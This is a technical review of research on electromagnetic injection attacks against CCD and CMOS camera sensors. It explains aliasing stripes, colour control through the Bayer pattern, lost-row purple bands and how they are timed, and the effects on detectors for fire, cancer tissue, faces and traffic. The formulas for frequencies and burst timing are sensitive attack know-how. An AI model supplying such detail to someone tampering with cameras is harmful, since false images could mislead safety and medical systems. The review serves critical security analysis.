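The attack became less effective with longer exposures, which the researchers attribute to the stronger contrast between the bars and the white background. They say higher gain also weakened it, but this is hard to reconcile with the attack's best result, which came at a gain of 8.7, the highest tested. All the frames show the same box, and at 30 frames per second each set of 500 covers only about 17 seconds. The 1% therefore shows that the attack can stop a scanner almost completely, but not how often it would do so in a warehouse.

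The same experiment shows how limited the method was in normal light. An induced signal of 10 brightness levels triples a pixel value of 5 but raises a value of 180 by less than 6%. Köhler and colleagues transmitted at most 100 milliwatts, and Ren and colleagues note that the resulting patterns were noticeable only in the dark. Köhler and colleagues also believed that an attacker could only brighten pixels, which would have made it impossible to draw anything on a white background.

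### Stripes from aliasing

Köhler and colleagues had noticed that the injected noise formed thin bars at one transmission frequency and thick bars at another. Ren and colleagues traced such patterns to aliasing, in which a fast signal appears slower because it is sampled too rarely. Aliasing also makes a wheel in a film seem to turn slowly when it makes almost exactly one full turn between frames.

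Suppose the attacker induces a regular wave with amplitude *V*, frequency *f* and phase φ, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts:

*s*(*t*) = *V* · sin(2π · *f* · *t* + φ)

The camera measures this wave once per pixel. If the sampling rate is *f*_s, it measures pixel number *n* at the time *t* = *n* / *f*_s and therefore records

*P*[*n*] = *V* · sin(2π · (*f* / *f*_s) · *n* + φ).

The ratio *f* / *f*_s is the number of cycles that the wave completes between one pixel and the next. Whole cycles make no difference, because a sine wave has the same value after each. Only the remainder counts, so the wave appears at the frequency

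*f*_alias = |*f* − *N* · *f*_s|,

where *N* is the whole number that gives the smallest result.

The example sensor samples at 20 MHz. A signal at 60.001 MHz completes 3.00005 cycles per pixel, and the camera registers only the fractional 0.00005 of a cycle. One apparent cycle therefore takes 20,000 pixels, or one millisecond, so the signal appears at 1 kHz. Each frame lasts 20 milliseconds and contains 20 of these cycles. Each cycle brightens some rows and darkens others, which produces 20 bright stripes separated by dark ones.

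The stripes are horizontal because the wave changes little within a row. A full apparent cycle covers 25 rows, so each 800-pixel row spans only 4% of it. If the apparent frequency is higher than the number of rows the camera reads per second, each row contains more than one cycle, and the stripes become vertical or slanted. They are exactly vertical if each row contains a whole number of cycles, since every row then starts at the same point of the wave.

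The table shows what different frequencies do to the example sensor. The coloured patterns in the last two rows come from the Bayer filter.

| Signal frequency | Cycles per pixel | Pattern in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 60.000 MHz | 3 | Evenly brighter or darker |
| 60.001 MHz | 3.00005 | 20 horizontal grey stripes |
| 60.100 MHz | 3.005 | 4 vertical grey stripes |
| 70.000 MHz | 3.5 | Even colour tint |
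| 70.001 MHz | 3.50005 | 20 horizontal coloured stripes |

Ren and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by covering a camera's lens and slowly changing the frequency. Black-and-white stripes appeared in some frequency bands and coloured ones in others, and tiny adjustments to the frequency changed the number of stripes. The interference must reach the analogue circuit, because a voltage that arrived after digitisation would not follow the pixel sampling rate in this way. Neither research team identified the exact wire or component.

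### Brightening and darkening

At an exact multiple of the sampling rate, the wave completes a whole number of cycles between pixels. The camera therefore catches it at the same point every time, and the formula reduces to a constant:

*P*[*n*] = *V* · sin(φ)

The stripes disappear, and the phase alone determines whether the picture becomes brighter or darker. At a phase of 90 degrees, the camera measures each pixel at the crest of the wave, which adds the amplitude *V*. At −90 degrees, it measures at the trough, which subtracts *V*. If *V* equals 60 brightness levels, a pixel that should read 150 reads 210 at the crest and 90 at the trough. At a phase of zero, the camera measures each pixel as the wave crosses zero, so even a strong signal has no effect.

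Köhler and colleagues had ruled out darkening pixels, but Ren and colleagues demonstrated it by writing the letters "NDSS" on a bright background. The background had an average pixel value of 181 and the letters 120. To draw a grey picture, they brightened the pixels that should be lighter than the picture's average and darkened the others. The strength of the signal at each pixel determined how much it changed.

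The frequency has to be extremely accurate. In the example, an error of 50 hertz, less than one part in a million, leaves one bright and one dark band across each frame, and these bands run through any shape the attacker draws. Ordinary quartz clocks differ from one another by more than that, so a frequency that works on one camera would probably need readjusting for another of the same model.

A perfectly tuned signal cannot push a pixel beyond the limits of the converter. Ren and colleagues tested this with background values from 0 to 250, taking 10 pictures at each level. On a black background, they could brighten a pixel by up to 127 levels but could not darken it. At a background value of 250, they could darken it by up to 123 levels but could not brighten it. At values in between, they could do both, which is why this attack works in ordinary light, while its predecessor was visible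 mainly in the dark.

### Choosing colours through the Bayer pattern

At 3.5 cycles per pixel, the camera catches the wave alternately at a crest and at a trough. The signal then brightens every second pixel and darkens the ones between:

*P*[*n*] = (−1)ⁿ · *V* · sin(φ)

On a sensor without colour filters, this would look like a fine pattern of lines or checks. Under a Bayer filter, however, pixels alternate between red and green in half the rows and between green and blue in the others. In a red-green row, the signal can therefore raise all the red values and lower all the green ones, or do the opposite if its phase is reversed. The attacker can choose the phase separately for the two types of row, which gives four basic combinations.

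Suppose the scene is grey, with a value of 100 in every pixel, and the signal adds or subtracts 40. After demosaicing, the colours are:

| Red-green rows | Green-blue rows | Red, green, blue | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red up, green down | Blue up, green down | 140, 60, 140 | Purple |
| Red up, green down | Green up, blue down | 140, 100, 60 | Orange |
| Green up, red down | Blue up, green down | 60, 100, 140 | Blue |
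| Green up, red down | Green up, blue down | 60, 140, 60 | Green |

In the second and third combinations, the signal raises the green value in one type of row and lowers it in the other, so the average stays at 100. Using different signal strengths for the two types of row produces the colours in between. Ren and colleagues showed orange, blue and purple letters and a rainbow of seven colours.

The method gives only partial control over colour. A colour has three values, but the attacker sets only two strengths, one for each type of row. Every increase in one pixel also comes with an equal decrease in its neighbour, so the total brightness of a block of four pixels stays the same unless a value reaches its limit. Ren and colleagues could produce any hue but could not control saturation, which is how vivid a colour is. The camera's white balance and other processing also shift the colour,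 so the researchers had to test the same type of camera first to correct for this.

Grey patterns need a transmission frequency that is a whole multiple of the sampling rate, and coloured ones need a half-multiple, so a single frequency cannot produce both. A realistic flame with a white centre and orange edges would need both, and Ren and colleagues suggest combining several frequencies. Full colour control would require setting the signal separately for each pixel, which means changing it more than 10 million times per second, whereas their method only has to vary it from row to row.

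### Tests on 15 cameras

Ren and colleagues tried the attack on nine analogue surveillance cameras and six digital cameras, all commercial products in their original metal cases with default settings. Stripes appeared on all 15, and the team could produce every hue on each. The cases therefore did not prevent the attack, a possibility that Köhler and colleagues had left open by testing bare circuit boards.

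The strongest signals brightened the analogue cameras' pictures by 114 to 156 levels, compared with 41 to 103 for the digital cameras. They also darkened the analogue cameras' pictures more. For five of the six digital cameras, Ren and colleagues list a usable frequency band for coloured patterns but none for grey ones, probably because the wiring of those cameras picks up too little of the signal at the frequencies that grey patterns need. The paper's claim that the attack can inject any grey or coloured picture therefore applies better to some of the cameras than to others.

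### Cancer slides and fire detection

For the practical tests, the researchers showed pictures on a monitor, recorded them with a CCD camera and passed the images to existing recognition models. Creating attacks injected a picture of the object, and hiding attacks covered the real object with stripes.

The medical test used Camelyon16, a collection of digitised tissue slides. Ren and colleagues picked one slide and cut it into small patches. They added cancer-like features to 100 healthy patches and covered the features of 100 cancerous ones. For fire detection, they selected 100 pictures with fire and 100 without from each of two collections and tested two models on both.

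The table gives the results before and after each attack. The numbers of false alarms are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded accuracy and detection rates.

| Test | Correct overall | Cancer patches or fires found, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patches, DSMIL | 66% → 40% | 59 → 33 | 27 → 53 |
| Fires in NASA 2018, YOLOv5 | 79% → 15% | 63 → 8 | 5 → 78 |
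| Fires in NASA 2018, FireNet | 77% → 18% | 58 → 9 | 4 → 73 |
| Fires in D-Fire, YOLOv5 | 83% → 21% | 68 → 11 | 2 → 69 |
| Fires in D-Fire, FireNet | 80% → 17% | 65 → 4 | 5 → 70 |

The fire results are strong. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 15% to 21% means that the attack steered the models towards the wrong answer. Random noise could hardly make a detector report fire in 70 or more of 100 pictures that contain none. The hiding results are weaker evidence of precise control, because even crude stripes might hide a fire by covering it. Ren and colleagues did not compare the stripes with unplanned interference of the same strength.

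The cancer results are much weaker. The model was right in only 66% of cases before the attack, and the false features added only about 26 false alarms among the 100 healthy patches. All 200 patches also came from one slide, so they share a tissue, stain and scanner. DSMIL is designed to classify a whole slide by combining evidence from many patches, and the test does not show whether errors in some patches would change that classification.

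In one medical experiment, Ren and colleagues attacked CCD cameras that were viewing a sample of kidney tissue rather than a monitor. The cameras belonged to two microscopes, one magnifying up to 135 times and the other up to 1,600 times, and the cancer pattern appeared in both pictures. This shows that the attack works on such equipment, though the team gives no diagnostic scores for this experiment.

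### QR codes, night scenes and human observers

QR codes suit the attack well because they are made of large black and white squares and contain redundant data that lets a scanner correct some errors. Ren and colleagues injected three codes, which contained a short text, a picture and a script, and more than 10 scanning systems decoded them correctly. This is evidence that the attack is possible, but its success rate is unknown because the researchers do not say how many attempts they made. They describe the picture and the script as malicious and warn that an injected code could also lead to a malicious website or a false payment.

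In the night test, the team added false cars and people to 60 low-light scenes and ran three object detectors on the results. YOLOv4 found the false car in 59 of the 60 scenes, YOLOv7 in 58 and Mask R-CNN in all of them. All three detected every false person. These are the highest success rates in the paper, but dark scenes are the easiest case because a black pixel can only become brighter and nothing in the background interferes with the injected object.

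The pattern can stay in the same place over many frames or change from frame to frame like an animation, so a check that accepts only objects visible in several consecutive frames might not stop it.

Ren and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge 24 pictures, half of them altered by the attack. The participants, who knew that some pictures were false, missed 54% of these and wrongly suspected 30% of the genuine ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. They missed 85% of the false cell pictures. The researchers had deliberately matched the patterns to the pictures' backgrounds. They describe the participants only as having diverse technical backgrounds, and a pathologist might recognise a false cancer cell more easily. Participants missed 55% of the false traffic pictures but rated those they noticed as easy to spot.

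### Laboratory conditions

Ren and colleagues used one analogue surveillance camera for all these case studies except the microscope demonstration. Its brightness changed more than that of any other camera they tested, in both directions, although they call it representative. The brightness of the least affected digital camera changed about a quarter as much. The success rates in the table may therefore be close to the best an attacker could achieve, and they might be considerably lower for other cameras.

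The antenna was only 7 centimetres from the camera in the case studies, although the team reached one metre in a separate demonstration with a directional antenna. They worked in a shielded chamber, which keeps their signal from disturbing other devices and blocks outside signals. A monitor cannot reproduce the brightness of sunlight, and the pictures on it did not move with the camera as a real scene would. Researchers can also match the injected object to the background more easily when they choose both in advance.

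None of the tests included a complete system that acts on the camera's picture. A fire alarm, for example, might also require smoke or heat, and a hospital might have a second person check an unexpected diagnosis. Such checks could prevent harm even if the recognition model failed as often as it did in the laboratory.

### CCD cameras today and claims about vehicles

The findings matter most where CCD cameras remain common. Köhler and colleagues mention microscopes, telescopes, military surveillance and the barcode scanners in large warehouses, which benefit from a sensor that exposes all its pixels at once. Ren and colleagues mention fire monitoring and security cameras. An attack is more realistic when the attacker can leave a small transmitter beside a fixed camera than when they must follow a moving target.

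Cars are a poor example of a target for this attack, despite the false cars and pedestrians in the night test. Köhler and colleagues note that CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced CCD sensors in autonomous vehicles. Ren and colleagues support their choice of night vision partly with a 2009 trade article on car cameras, which is weak evidence about current vehicles. The *Rainbow Artifacts* paper shows a false white car on a road as a possible result of an attack on a CCD sensor, but the researchers composed the picture as an illustration. No published experiment has used this method to insert a false car into the image from a camera on a moving vehicle.

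## Electromagnetic injection into CMOS cameras and their cables

CMOS cameras react to radio-frequency interference differently from CCD cameras. The best-documented effect arises on the camera link, where a short burst of interference can destroy whole rows of the image and give the rows below them false colours, usually purple. *GlitchHiker*, by Jiang and colleagues, explains this effect and shows how to control where the coloured bands appear. Other researchers have produced translucent stripes that seem to come from the sensor's analogue circuits.

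### How interference gets past the paired wires

Owners of iPhones, Pixel phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi cameras had posted photos with purple stripes online since at least 2012, and some suspected electromagnetic interference. Jiang and colleagues later reproduced the stripes on a Raspberry Pi camera, first with electrostatic pulses and then with a steady radio-frequency signal.

To find where the interference entered, they lengthened the connection between sensor and processor to 30 centimetres. They then held a magnetic probe over three points in turn, shielding the other two each time. The stripes appeared only when the probe was over the cable, which is good evidence that the interference entered during transmission and not at the sensor.

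The link's paired wires cancel interference only if it affects both equally. Suppose the two wires are at 300 and 100 millivolts, a difference of +200 millivolts, which the receiver reads as a 1. Interference that adds 300 millivolts to both wires raises them to 600 and 400, and the difference is still +200. But if it adds 300 to the first wire and 550 to the second, they rise to 600 and 650, the difference becomes −50, and the receiver reads a 0.

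Jiang and colleagues measured both wires with an oscilloscope during an attack and found that the interference disturbed them to different degrees, so part of it remained in the difference between their signals. Even a small imbalance can be enough if the interference is strong.

### How one damaged row shifts the rest

A single wrong bit can affect more than one pixel because of how the receiver handles errors. The Raspberry Pi writes incoming rows into memory one after another, using a pointer to mark where the next row goes. When the Pi discards a damaged row, it doesn't advance the pointer, so the next valid row takes the missing row's place and all later rows move up by one.

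Jiang and colleagues found this behaviour in the source code of the Pi's camera driver, and the engineers who wrote the driver confirmed it. File sizes also showed that data was missing. A raw picture of 640 by 480 pixels normally took up 384,000 bytes, or 800 per row, but one recorded during an attack took up only 380,928. The difference equals about 3.8 rows, so file size gives only a rough measure of how many rows were lost.

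### Why the colours change

A row that moves up by one place lands where the processor expects the other pair of Bayer colours. The table shows what happens to the start of a picture when rows 2 and 5 go missing:

| Place in the picture | Row that ends up there | Colours measured | Colours the processor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B G B G | B G B G |
| 2 | 3 | B G B G | G R G R |
| 3 | 4 | G R G R | B G B G |
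| 4 | 6 | G R G R | G R G R |
| 5 | 7 | B G B G | B G B G |

The loss of row 2 shifts each later row up one place, so the processor assigns it the wrong colours. The loss of row 5 shifts the rows after it up a second place, and because the colour grid repeats every two rows, their colours are right again. This leaves a band of false colour between the two lost rows. If row 5 had arrived intact, the false colours would have continued to the bottom of the picture.

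The colours switch only when an odd number of neighbouring rows is lost. If rows 2 and 3 both go missing, row 4 takes the place of row 2. Both are green-red rows, so the colours are still correct, although the picture is two rows short.

Inside a band, the processor treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green. For an evenly coloured surface with the values *R*, *G* and *B*, simple demosaicing therefore gives:

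new red = *G*, new green = (*R* + *B*) / 2, new blue = *G*

| Surface | Original red, green, blue | Values inside the band | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green leaf | 60, 140, 80 | 140, 70, 140 | Purple |
| Red car | 200, 60, 40 | 60, 120, 60 | Green |
| Blue car | 40, 60, 200 | 60, 120, 60 | Green |
| Grey road | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120, 120 | Grey |

The red car and the blue car look the same because the new red and blue values both come from the green pixels. Every colour turns into a shade of purple, green or grey. Jiang and colleagues showed the same shift on a standard colour chart, where green patches turned purple, red ones turned green, and the six patches from white to black did not change.

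Greys stay grey only if the red, green and blue pixels give equal readings. In raw data, green readings are usually higher, and Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason most bands look purple. White balance normally corrects the difference. For example, a grey road might give raw red, green and blue readings of 80, 120 and 80, and the camera might multiply red and blue by 1.5 to make all three 120. Inside a band, the raw readings become 120, 80 and 120, and the same correction turns them into 180, 80 and 180, a strong purple. Real grey surfaces may therefore change colour more than the chart suggests.

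### Testing the row-loss explanation

If missing rows cause the bands, deleting the same rows from a clean picture should produce the same result. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested this with four CMOS sensors in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. They displayed 100 photographs on a monitor and recorded each with and without interference. They then used the edges of the bands to work out which rows were missing, and deleted those rows from the clean recording.

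They compared the raw pictures by structural similarity. Two clean recordings of the same photograph scored about 0.9 rather than 1 because of noise. An attacked picture scored only about 0.5 against its clean counterpart, but about 0.9 against its simulated copy. When the simulation deleted random rows instead, the score was about 0.5. The missing rows therefore account for nearly all the difference between clean and attacked pictures.

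The match is partly guaranteed, because the researchers took the positions of the missing rows from the attacked pictures. The test shows that row loss can reproduce the bands, but the simulation cannot predict which rows a given signal will destroy. All four sensors also sent their data to a Raspberry Pi. Because the receiver determines how a damaged row is handled, tests with one type of receiver are weak evidence of how others behave.

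### Rows from another frame

The pictures always have their full height, even when rows are missing, because the Pi does not clear its memory before it writes a new frame. If 100 of 1,080 rows go missing, the remaining 980 fill the upper part of the memory, and the bottom 100 places still contain rows from an earlier frame. When the packet that marks the end of the frame arrives, the processor treats the mixture as one complete picture.

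The end-of-frame packet can also get lost. The receiver then keeps writing until the next end-of-frame packet arrives, so rows from the following frame can fill the gap. Jiang and colleagues call both cases content stitching. In their simulation study, Zhang and colleagues assume that the missing rows always come from the following frame. Their experiments could hardly have shown which frame the rows came from, because a photograph on a monitor looks the same in every frame.

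When only a few rows are missing, the stitching is practically invisible. Longer bursts destroy more rows, so part of the scene disappears, everything below it moves up, and an older or newer strip appears at the bottom. In a moving scene, a person can vanish from the picture or appear in it twice. For their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues found by trial a burst length that reliably produced bands without visible stitching.

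### Timing the interference by the camera's emissions

Unless the attacker times the signal to the camera's frames, the bands appear at random heights and move from frame to frame. As in the CCD attack by Ren and colleagues, the attacker can detect the start of a frame from stray emissions. Each change of voltage on the data wires causes a brief current, which produces a magnetic field outside the cable.

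The emissions have a recognisable rhythm because of how CSI-2 organises its data. *EMPalm* (2025), a study of stealing palm prints through such emissions, describes each row as a short start packet, a long packet with the pixel values and a short end packet. Brief pauses separate the rows, and further pauses separate the frames.

Jiang and colleagues detected this timing with a small magnetic probe. When the probe sensed the start of a frame, their equipment waited a set time and sent its signal during the next frame. The equipment itself added a delay of less than 100 nanoseconds, far less than the time needed to send one row. Because they knew the frame rate, they could then repeat the interference at the same point in each later frame.

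Timing an attack on a CMOS camera is much easier than on a CCD camera, where a pattern can require accuracy to a single pixel. At 30 frames per second and 1,080 rows, each row takes up to 31 microseconds, about 600 times as long as a pixel in a CCD camera that reads 20 million pixels per second. If the attacker's estimate of the frame rate is off by 0.01%, a band moves by about a tenth of a row per frame, or about 32 rows over ten seconds, so the attacker has to correct the timing regularly to keep the band steady.

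### Setting a band's position and height

The rows travel in order from top to bottom, so the time at which a burst arrives determines the height at which it acts. If *F* is the frame rate, Δ*t* the delay after the start of the frame and Δ*T* the time between two bursts, then

start of the band = Δ*t* · *F*, and height of the band = Δ*T* · *F*,

both as fractions of the picture's height. A frame at 30 frames per second lasts 33.3 milliseconds. A burst after 10 milliseconds starts a band 30% of the way down, at about row 324 of 1,080. Another burst 5 milliseconds later ends it, so the band covers 15% of the picture, or about 162 rows. A longer delay moves the band down, and a longer interval makes it taller.

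The formulas hold only if the camera spends the whole 33.3 milliseconds sending rows. If it finished in 25 milliseconds and then paused, the same two bursts would produce a band that started 40% of the way down and covered 20% of the picture. An attacker would have to measure how long sending the rows takes on a camera of the same model.

Regular bursts produce several bands. For *N* equal bands with equal gaps, the interval is

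Δ*T* = 1 / (2 · *N* · *F*),

because each band needs one burst to start it and another to end it. At 30 frames per second, this gives 16.7 milliseconds for one band, 8.3 for two and 5.6 for three. Jiang and colleagues produced up to nine bands in a single picture with intervals that closely match the formula. Irregular intervals gave bands of different heights.

The attacker can therefore choose how many bands appear, where they start and how tall they are, but cannot draw a shape, because each band runs across the full width of the picture. The bands' colours depend on the scene and are hard to predict exactly. When Jiang and colleagues simulated bands in advance, the real ones sometimes had different colours because the camera had changed its exposure or gain.

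### Tests on eight cameras

Jiang and colleagues tested eight camera systems, and all eight were vulnerable. Three were development boards with separate camera modules. The other five were sealed, unmodified consumer products: two dashcams, a home surveillance camera, an access-control terminal and Google's first Pixel phone. Each system showed both coloured bands and content stitching, and the team could control the position, height and number of bands.

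The products were vulnerable in their original housings, although the antenna was always within about 30 centimetres. A single band misled object detectors in most of the test pictures. The effective frequencies varied by model, presumably because the wiring differs. Eight models are too few to estimate what share of all CMOS cameras is vulnerable, but they come from several manufacturers and show that the problem is not limited to hobbyist boards.

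The explanation is less well supported for the sealed products than for the Raspberry Pi, because Jiang and colleagues examined the driver code and error log only on the Pi. The other cameras showed the same bands, so the cause is probably the same, but their software may handle missing rows somewhat differently.

### Pixels that change without a missing row

Interference can corrupt pixel values in a CMOS camera as well as cause row loss. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two effects in their 2026 study of attack detection, where corrupted values appear as scattered bright or coloured dots. They covered part of a sensor against light and recorded what those pixels measured. Interference raised the average value of the brightest covered pixel in a picture from about 50 to 680, but raised the median value of all covered pixels only from 16 to 18.

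Missing rows cannot produce these bright dots, because a dark row stays dark when it moves up. Something must have changed individual pixel values. The cause could be digital, since flipping the highest bit of a 10-bit pixel can raise its value from 16 to 528, but some damaged rows would then have to pass the receiver's error check. The cause could also be interference in the analogue circuits. The measurements do not show which explanation is right.

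### Rainbow stripes

The *Rainbow Artifacts* paper by Zhang and colleagues makes a stronger case for an analogue effect. The researchers connected a CMOS sensor to a Raspberry Pi and transmitted a radio signal whose strength rose and fell regularly. At one precisely set frequency, semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture. They could reproduce the effect, which looks quite different from the purple bands:

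| | Purple bands | Rainbow bands |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Swapped, and dependent on the scene | Red, green and blue tints over the scene |
| Position of objects | Slightly too high below a missing row | No shift reported |
| Likely cause | Missing rows on the camera link | Interference before digitisation |
| Evidence for the cause | Driver code, error log, voltage measurements, simulation | Appearance of the bands and their response to the signal |

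Zhang and colleagues state that the rainbow bands occur without packet loss and consider it "highly likely" that the signal acts directly on the sensor's pixels. They found that the bands became wider and fewer when the signal's strength rose and fell faster. They suspect that the signal interacts with the sensor's readout before digitisation.

Aliasing could explain this seemingly backward result. Suppose a sensor reads 50,000 rows per second. A disturbance that repeats 30,000 times per second would appear at the difference, 20,000 cycles per second, and each cycle would cover 2.5 rows. At 45,000 repetitions per second, the difference is 5,000, so each cycle would cover 10 rows and the bands would be wider. Zhang and colleagues did not make this calculation for their sensor, and aliasing alone would not explain the separate colours.

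The evidence for an analogue cause is therefore indirect. The antenna was 5 centimetres from the cable, the part that Jiang and colleagues had identified as the entry point for purple bands. An analogue effect is still possible because the cable also powers the sensor, and *CamPI* has shown that interference can enter CMOS cameras through the power supply. Zhang and colleagues report no error log and no test with parts of the system shielded, either of which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. They leave the root cause to future work.

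If they are right, the receiver's error check would not catch the rainbow bands as it does damaged rows.

### Did CMOS cameras show aliasing earlier?

In *GhostShot*, published in February 2025, Ren and colleagues reported no "similar phenomena" in CMOS cameras. They did not claim that such cameras were immune, and they called for further research. The rainbow bands reported a few months later seem to contradict that finding, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as previously undocumented.

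Similar stripes had appeared in CMOS cameras by 2023, in research on mobile payment. *Advancing Mobile Interoperability and Security Through Controlled Magnetic Fields* (Dai, 2025) describes MagCode, which sends data to a phone's camera from an NFC reader, the kind of terminal used for contactless payment. The reader's magnetic field oscillates about 13.56 million times per second. When a phone's camera is close to the reader, black and white stripes appear in the dark picture, and software decodes them like a barcode.

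Dai explains the stripes by aliasing, as Ren and colleagues did for CCD cameras. The difference is that a CMOS sensor reads a whole line of pixels at once, so the field has the same effect on every pixel in the line. The number of stripes is

*n* = *C* · |*f* − *N* · *f*_line| / *f*_line,

where *C* is the number of lines in the picture, *f* the frequency of the field, *f*_line the number of lines the sensor reads per second, and *N* the whole number that makes the difference smallest. With 3,000 lines and 500,000 lines per second, a field at 13.501 MHz gives 6 stripes and one at 13.502 MHz gives 12.

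On an iPhone X, the number of stripes increased as Dai raised the frequency in one-kilohertz steps. This is better evidence for analogue interference than the rainbow pictures alone, because the model predicts this increase and a random transmission error would not cause it. Dai also tested the effect on 11 phone models from eight manufacturers. He does not identify the exact circuit either.

Ren and colleagues cite MagCode, so by "similar phenomena" they probably meant the detailed shapes and colours they could draw with a CCD camera. On that reading, their statement still holds, because MagCode and the rainbow experiment both produced stripes, and neither placed a chosen shape at a chosen point in the picture. Such control is difficult with a CMOS sensor because a signal has to affect some pixels in a line and spare others that the sensor reads at the same moment.

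Köhler and colleagues found no usable effect in their CMOS tests, possibly because of how they searched. They started at 50 MHz, well above the frequency of an NFC reader, and moved up in steps of 1 MHz. An effect that appears only at a precise frequency could easily fall between two steps. They also said that other attacks on CMOS sensors might still work.

### Later attacks and the missing tests on car cables

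Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses the purple bands against new kinds of software rather than finding new ways into the camera. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), for example, attacks programs that follow objects through a video. It generates the stripes in a differentiable simulation so that an optimiser can adjust their position and width. The simulation attributes the stripes to interference on either the camera link or the path to the analogue-to-digital converter, although experiments suggest that these produce different patterns. Simulated stripes can show how a tracker would respond, but not whether an attacker could produce them in a real camera. *CamPI* is the main recent attack to use a new route into the camera, through the power supply.

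None of these studies tested the long serial links common in cars, such as GMSL and FPD-Link. These links can carry camera data over several metres of shielded cable, while most of the experiments used short connections inside a device or an exposed cable on a laboratory bench. The two dashcams are sold for use in cars, but they record video and are not used to steer.

Longer cables are not always easier to attack. In their detection study, Zhang and colleagues tested five cable lengths from 16 to 100 centimetres. The interference disturbed the covered pixels least with the longest cable and more strongly at 30 and 75 centimetres, probably because a cable's length changes its resonant frequencies. A car's camera link also differs from a Raspberry Pi's in its shielding and in its sending and receiving chips, which may handle errors differently. It is therefore unclear whether the purple bands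 would appear on such a link.

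## How electromagnetic artefacts affect perception models

A coloured band from electromagnetic injection changes the colours in part of a picture but leaves most shapes intact. Object detectors still make mistakes on such pictures. The number of mistakes depends on the model, the number of bands and how the researchers define a mistake.

### One band in driving pictures

Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, on a monitor. They recorded the pictures with a Raspberry Pi camera and two dashcams while injecting one band at varying heights and widths. The interference was therefore real, although the streets were only pictures on a screen. Four object detectors then processed the recordings. The table shows the share of attacks that caused each kind of error, averaged over the three cameras:

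| Detector | Any error | Object hidden | Object created | Object altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

An attack counted as successful if it hid, created or altered at least one object anywhere in the picture, which is far easier than causing an error of the attacker's choice. Suppose a scene contains ten objects and the band hides each with an independent probability of 14%. At least one object then disappears in 78% of pictures (1 − 0.86¹⁰), close to the 77% average hiding rate in these tests, yet the detector still finds 86% of the objects. An error on a distant parked car also counts as much as one on a pedestrian in front of the vehicle.

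Further errors in the same picture do not affect this measure. In another test, when Jiang and colleagues increased the number of bands from one to ten, the success rate rose only from 93.1% to 97.3%.

They do not report how often a detector gave different results for two clean recordings of the same picture. If a distant car scores close to the confidence threshold, ordinary noise can make it appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Some of the attack's successes may be due to this noise.

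The team also tried to cause specific errors. They simulated bands on stored pictures, searched for the positions and widths that produced the chosen error, and then injected the same pattern into a real camera. In their three examples, the model missed a truck, detected a person who wasn't there and identified a traffic light as a stop sign. They describe the set-up as ideal and give no success rate. On a road, an attacker would need to see the camera's output and compute a new pattern as the scene changed.

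### Faces

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on face detection using 100 pictures from a public face collection and surveillance videos. They recorded the pictures with a development board, a home surveillance camera and a Pixel phone. They counted an attack as successful if the number of detected faces changed, which happened in 80.4% of attacks with FaceNet and 76.3% with RetinaFace.

Faces disappeared about four times as often as false ones appeared. With FaceNet, the rates were 64.7% and 15.7%. A band can easily disturb a face, especially if it crosses the eyes, nose or mouth, but it probably rarely creates anything that looks like one. Counting faces can also understate the damage, because a picture that loses one real face and gains a false one counts as unchanged.

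Jiang and colleagues also observed that a face recognition system could identify a false face as an enrolled person. In access control, this error would matter more than a missed face, but they do not report how often it happened.

### Pictures from a real street

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, moved the experiment outdoors, placing a camera on a bridge over slow road traffic. They photographed each scene twice in quick succession, once normally and once during injection, which gave 94 pairs of pictures. At least three annotators labelled the people, cars, trucks and buses in them.

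The researchers measured mean average precision, the average precision averaged over the classes of object. They also manually removed errors that the attack had not caused, then counted the pictures in which it hid or created at least one object. They first tested publicly available models, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on clean pictures of the street.

| Detector | Mean average precision of the public model, clean → attacked | Attacked pictures with an error, public model | Attacked pictures with an error, fine-tuned model |
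|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.0% → 10.9% | 65.1% | 27.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 26.9% → 21.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| Co-DETR | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.5% | 5.3% |

The public models did poorly even on clean pictures, partly because people and cars look small from a bridge. Fine-tuning helped greatly, especially with Co-DETR, which then made an error in only 5 of the 94 attacked pictures. That result may be too favourable, because the error rates cover all 94 pairs and so the tests apparently included scenes used for fine-tuning. A model trained on a clean picture taken a moment before the attacked one may have partly memorised where the cars were.

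Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 85 pairs of pictures from Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The public version of Faster R-CNN made errors in 76.7% of the attacked pictures, and the fine-tuned version in 41.2%. Jiang and colleagues had reported 98.5% for the same type of detector. The studies used different selections of pictures and probably different versions of the model, but Zhang and colleagues counted errors more strictly, which suggests that the 98.5% figure includes errors that the bands did not cause.

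The detectors also failed in different ways. In the street pictures, the fine-tuned YOLOv8 reported 34 trucks that did not exist, apparently because it mistook large areas of false colour for parts of a truck. Faster R-CNN mostly missed small objects. It first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, and the bands often prevented it from proposing the right regions.

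Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of attack detection includes another 90 street pictures with real interference. The researchers chose pictures in which at least one of Co-DETR, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv12 missed an object, mislabelled one or detected one that wasn't there. The pictures therefore show that attacks can still mislead recent detectors, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

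### Rainbow bands

In the *Rainbow Artifacts* study, Zhang and colleagues displayed 93 street scenes on a monitor and recorded them with and without real interference. The translucent bands reduced the accuracy of all six detectors, though by less than the success rates for purple bands might suggest. Four small YOLO models lost 14% to 18% of their mean average precision, DETR lost 9% and Faster R-CNN lost 5%.

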